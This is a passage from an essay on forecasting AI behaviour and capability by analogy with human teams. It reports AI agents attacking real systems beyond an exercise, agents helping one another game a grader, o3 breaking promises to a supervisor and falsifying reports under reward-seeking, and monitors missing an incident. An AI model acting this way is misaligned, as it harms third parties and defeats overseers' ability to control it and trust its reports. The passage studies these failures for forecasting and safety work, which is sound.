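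Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more like a security contestant who has misread the rules. It correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the real and fictional targets had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A single run can make a model's restraint look more dependable than it is. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it kept attacking in most of the runs.

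Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It could not identify a single cause in the models' training. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Training that favours the grader

The agents at OpenAI made extraordinary efforts to satisfy a scoring system. Research on training suggests one possible reason. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

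Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to these, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
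3. They gave both copies the same tasks. A copy that sides with the grader should be less honest after the first set of documents than after the second, and a copy that sides with the leaders should be more honest.

The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often treated the other parties as having the same preference.

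Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
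|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so 87 per cent was roughly its normal rate. But the model could keep its word, and broke it just 9 per cent of the time when it expected the grader to reward honesty. An evaluator who tested it only under those conditions would have thought it trustworthy.

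The results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report, and for choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed much less. The effect was also stronger in models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

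This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but it comes from one training run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Nobody has reported using this method on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so this effect of reinforcement learning is a plausible but unproven explanation of their interest in the scoring.

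### People chasing a leaderboard

Speedrunners openly follow their grader, the leaderboard, rather than the game's designers. The designers meant walls to stop players, but the leaderboard rewards anyone who gets through them. Speedrunners also adapt to details of the rules, such as the one behind the half press in Super Mario 64. In a version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment where the leaderboard rewarded what the designers didn't intend, speedrunners would probably look like extreme reward-seekers.

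The difference is that the players wrote the rules together, and a run that follows them deceives no one. The equivalent of o3's broken promise would be a trick that the rules forbid but the referee can't see. The Trackmania players used such tricks, and Cecil's evidence suggests the Diablo run did too. Some people chasing a leaderboard therefore behave like the late version of o3. Nobody has tested how many would do so if they felt safe from discovery, so a forecaster has no human figure to compare with the 87 and 9 per cent.

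Many players also seem to want more than a high position. The Diablo investigation renewed interest in the game, and players began openly choosing a favourable dungeon and racing through it. One of them finished in 5 minutes 0.87 seconds, far slower than Maselewski's time but in a single unbroken run. Cecil's group eventually beat the disputed record honestly, with a tool-assisted run that takes 1 minute 46 seconds under the archive's timing rules.

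Some of the agents at OpenAI gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, so the agents were not purely chasing their own scores. Human teams show this kind of loyalty too. The agents' loyalty helped their group but did nothing to protect Hugging Face or the people running the test.

### Why one copy's restraint is weak evidence

People and AI systems both exploit loose scoring, cheat when they expect to get away with it, and help one another cheat. The events of 2026 reasonably support using human teams to predict these behaviours in AI. The assumption that a member of an AI group will object and call for help is harder to justify. In human teams, this depends largely on members having different values and interests, whereas about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model.

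Suppose 700 people are doing something wrong, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97 per cent. Now suppose the 700 are copies of one model, with a 10 per cent chance that training has produced a model whose copies each report wrongdoing 5 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that it has produced one whose copies never do. The average copy still has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, but the chance that at least one reports is only about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of correlation, which also makes similar ideas less useful in the best-of-n model.

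The contrast is less sharp in practice. Employers hire people who resemble one another, and colleagues share the same pay and the same fear of dismissal. Outsiders at Citizen Lab found NSO's exploit on a victim's phone. Copies of a model also don't all act alike, and some agents refused or vetoed part of the Hugging Face attack. But copies differ mainly through chance and what they have seen, so one refusal shows only that the model sometimes refuses. In reruns of Anthropic's research model, the restraint in the original incident was the less common result.

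Researchers can measure how often a model holds back by putting it in the same situation many times. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement for a single agent. But if ten agents each independently have a 30 per cent chance of doing something harmful, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well its simulation predicts what the models would do on real systems.

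One advantage of shared dispositions is that developers can improve every copy at once through better training, whereas an organisation has to persuade or replace its members one at a time.

Developers can also use other AI systems to monitor the agents, but these don't always judge independently. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too would have concluded from its reasoning that the systems were simulated. In the OpenAI case, it was Hugging Face that shut out the remaining agents, on 13 July.

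## Making the forecast step by step

People often forecast by analogy, but many stop after thinking of one case that fits what they already expect. The US Environmental Protection Agency once approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tells this story and reports an experiment with a more careful method.

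### An experiment with analogies

Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. The conflicts included a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between two countries over a dam, and each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which listed outcome was closest to how that case had ended. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome noted for the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

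| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' own judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Most similar case, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert listed one case | 53 | 38% |
| Expert listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Forecasts were much better when experts listed several cases, but averaging the cases does not explain why. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases, and each was right only about 40 per cent of the time. Perhaps a longer list is more likely to include a close match, or people who can list several cases know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the experts determined how many cases they listed.

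In 22 forecasts, experts overruled their own lists by predicting something that didn't match the listed cases. Only 25 per cent of these predictions were right, while the fixed rule would have been right in 45 per cent. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference.

The evidence comes from only eight conflicts, in which people chose among a few options. Forecasts about AI often require estimating a number for a task with no close precedent. Green and Armstrong cite an earlier study in which a similar method predicted sales during promotions no better than an expert buyer did.

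They also repeat an anecdote about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which analogies did help with a numerical forecast. Kahneman's team was designing a school course and expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known this when making the original guess, but hadn't used it.

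### The procedure

The steps below adapt this method to forecasts that use human teams as a stand-in for AI. Nobody has tested the adapted version.

1. State an outcome that other people can check, and a date. Specify what evidence will count. On 12 October 2026, for example, the highest claimed saving for integer multiplication on Big O Speedrun was 5 per cent above the highest that a human had verified.
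2. Decide whether the forecast is about what is possible, how large or fast an improvement will be, or how an AI will behave, because each needs different evidence.
3. Choose several teams whose task and situation resemble the AI's, before looking at how well they did. Include projects that failed, such as Polymath5. Decide in advance how to turn their results into a forecast.
4. Check that the task has a cheap and reliable checker. Without one, a team's record depends heavily on how good its judges were, and the AI may have better or worse ones.
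5. List what changes when an AI does the work. This includes the cost and latency of an attempt, the number of copies, how similar their attempts are, and what the AI will refuse to do.
6. Adjust the teams' results for these changes, using a low and a high value for each, and give the forecast as a range.
7. Name a result that would count against the forecast.

Most of the guesswork is in adjusting for the AI. Cost is easy to underestimate, because people tend to report what a success cost and leave out the failures. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But the model made progress on only 372 of about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem on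 which the model made progress. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which raises the cost per solution to between $1,700 and $17,000.

In the best-of-n model, a thousand copies whose ideas have a correlation of 0.5 do only as well as about 56 independent ones. For steps that must happen in sequence, the forecaster should use the speed of a single copy. Refusals can outweigh everything else. For instance, the AI Security Institute's success rates come from models without their safeguards, so they may not apply to the public versions.

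Once an AI has a long enough track record on the task itself, the forecaster should forecast from that instead. Erdil and Sevilla's tests on video games give an idea of how long is enough. With only three records, a forecast based on one game's own curve was barely better than predicting no change (an error of 3.54 per cent against 3.55). Adding information from other games reduced the error to 3.29 per cent. With twenty records, the other games no longer helped, and both methods had an error of about 1.2 per cent.

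### When the team's tools include AI

A team's record from 2020 mostly shows what people could do with ordinary software. Since about 2025, teams' software has often included AI, so a forecaster who uses a recent record to predict AI performance may be partly basing the prediction on AI's own results.

Work on prime gaps shows how quickly the two can become mixed. Polymath8's limit of 246 lasted from 2014 until 2026, when Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 without AI. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, one AI lab then built on Stadlmann's work to reach 212, and a larger AI company reached 186. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers OpenAI's part in the episode.

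Stadlmann published separately, so we know that people working without AI made 6 of the 60 units of progress. That understates their contribution, because the lab that reached 212 was refining a person's idea. theHigherGeometer thinks Stadlmann's improvement was small because the new technique was the real achievement, and perhaps because rumours of an AI result left little time to refine that technique. A forecaster should therefore record who had the idea separately from who improved the number.

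Sometimes there is no separate human result. The Grothendieck constant measures how far a standard shortcut for certain hard optimisation problems can overestimate the true answer. Meka and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, showed that the constant's first decimal digit is 7. They credit a long collaboration between people and an AI research system they built. Their result is good evidence of what people can do with AI, but it can't serve as a baseline for people without it.

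The easiest way to exclude AI's contribution is to use records from before 2025, though an AI may have seen the published solutions in training. If the forecaster needs a recent record, they can look for the last result before AI was involved, such as Stadlmann's 240, or for a test that measured the AI's contribution separately, as in Trackmania. If nobody has separated the contributions, the record can only be used to predict what people and AI will do together.

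### Forecasting progress on integer multiplication

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released its multiplication algorithm, which lowered the power of log n by κ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Suppose that on that day a forecaster wanted to use Polymath8 to predict how far other people would raise κ by 6 December.

Both situations began with a breakthrough whose author had made little effort to get a good number, and in both, volunteers could divide up the work of improving that number and easily check their results. The main difference was that the volunteers in 2026 had AI. A real forecast should use several teams, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

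Polymath8 cut Zhang's limit about 15,000-fold in roughly two months. Progress then stopped until Maynard's new idea appeared, about six months after Zhang's announcement. This suggests four predictions:

- **Shape:** almost all the improvement, counted in powers of ten, will come in the first third of the time before a new idea replaces the method.
- **Speed:** at Polymath8's pace, this burst will last two months. With AI it could be much shorter. The two efforts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, 11 days for agents against five years of funding for people, give a ratio of 166. If AI speeds up the work by anywhere from 1 to 166 times, the burst will last between nine hours and two months. The middle of that range, in terms of ratios, is about five days.
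- **Plateau:** after the burst, κ will rise by less than 10 per cent until a new idea arrives. With the same adjustment, that will take between one day and six months, with two weeks as the middle value.
- **Size:** if the 15,000-fold improvement carries over, κ will reach about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

A steady rise over the whole two months would count against the forecasts of both shape and plateau.

| Part | Forecast | Result | Score |
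|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Nearly all the gain comes early | At least 95% of it came in six days | Right |
| Speed | Nine hours to two months | Six days or less | Right, but a wide range |
| Plateau | Rise of less than 10% after the burst | 88% in the next ten days or so | Wrong |
| Next idea | One day to six months | About seven weeks | Right, but a wide range |
| Size | κ of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ by about 22 October | Far too low |

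We can score the shape without knowing every later record, because κ has a maximum. Harvey suggests calling the lowest achievable power of log n the "exponent of integer multiplication". This exponent can't be less than 0, since any method has to read all n digits, so κ can't exceed 1. κ could therefore rise by at most 54.8 powers of ten from its starting value, and contributors had covered 52.0 of them by 12 October. The test was fairly lenient, though, because the starting value was so tiny that even large later improvements would add little on this scale.

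The plateau forecast failed on κ's own scale. The record that 1337isnot1337 set around 22 October was 88 per cent above the best from 12 October, and that single step added 1.4 per cent. The same ten days look almost flat on a scale of powers of ten, so the forecaster has to choose the scale beforehand. It also helps to specify how long a plateau must last, because a search can slow down and then recover, as Dağlı and colleagues' search did.

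OpenAI's 24 November proof about the Fourier transform did contain a new idea. On 7 December, Vitalik linked to an article about that proof and noted that the October multiplication algorithm was already not optimal.

The forecast of the improvement's size was too low by 48 powers of ten. The 15,000-fold improvement in Polymath8 mostly reflected how much room Zhang had left in the original number, and there was no reason to expect OpenAI's model to have left the same amount. The forecaster could have seen this on the first day, because 2⁻¹⁸² looks like a value chosen to make the proof convenient. It would have been better to forecast where κ would end up between its starting value and 1, or not to forecast the size at all.

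This example can't validate the procedure, because anyone who already knows the result can choose a scale and a speed-up that fit it. A fair test would require someone to publish a forecast like this on the day of the next breakthrough.

### Forecasting the cost of breaking into a network

The procedure works much worse when the human evidence is about a different quantity from the one being forecast. Suppose that in November 2026 someone wanted to predict how much it would cost for an AI to break into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

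The forecaster starts with the institute's estimate that The Last Ones takes people 20 hours, and assumes that a hardened network takes two to ten times as long, or 40 to 200 hours. The forecaster also assumes that experts charge $100 an hour, which gives a range of $4,000 to $20,000. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so even the low end of the forecast was 24 times too high.

Most of the error came from the hourly rate. The model's median time was 15.4 hours, so the low estimate of hours was 2.6 times too high. But the model cost about $11 an hour to run, a ninth of the assumed wage. The effect of the hourly rate is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, whose median time of 42.6 hours was within the predicted range but whose cost of $429 was less than an eighth of the low cost estimate. Both models had extra access, which may have shortened the attacks but doesn't explain the low hourly cost.

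Several warning signs were visible before the result:

- The human evidence was in hours and the forecast was in dollars. Converting one to the other required a wage, and nobody pays an AI a wage.
- The 20 hours was only an estimate, and for an easier network.
- The forecast relied on a single comparison.
- Direct evidence of AI's costs already existed. The search of OpenBSD was a different task, but at less than $20 a run it showed how little an attempt could cost.
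- Success rates were changing quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled the success rate on The Last Ones. If the cost per attempt stays the same, that alone halves the cost of each success.
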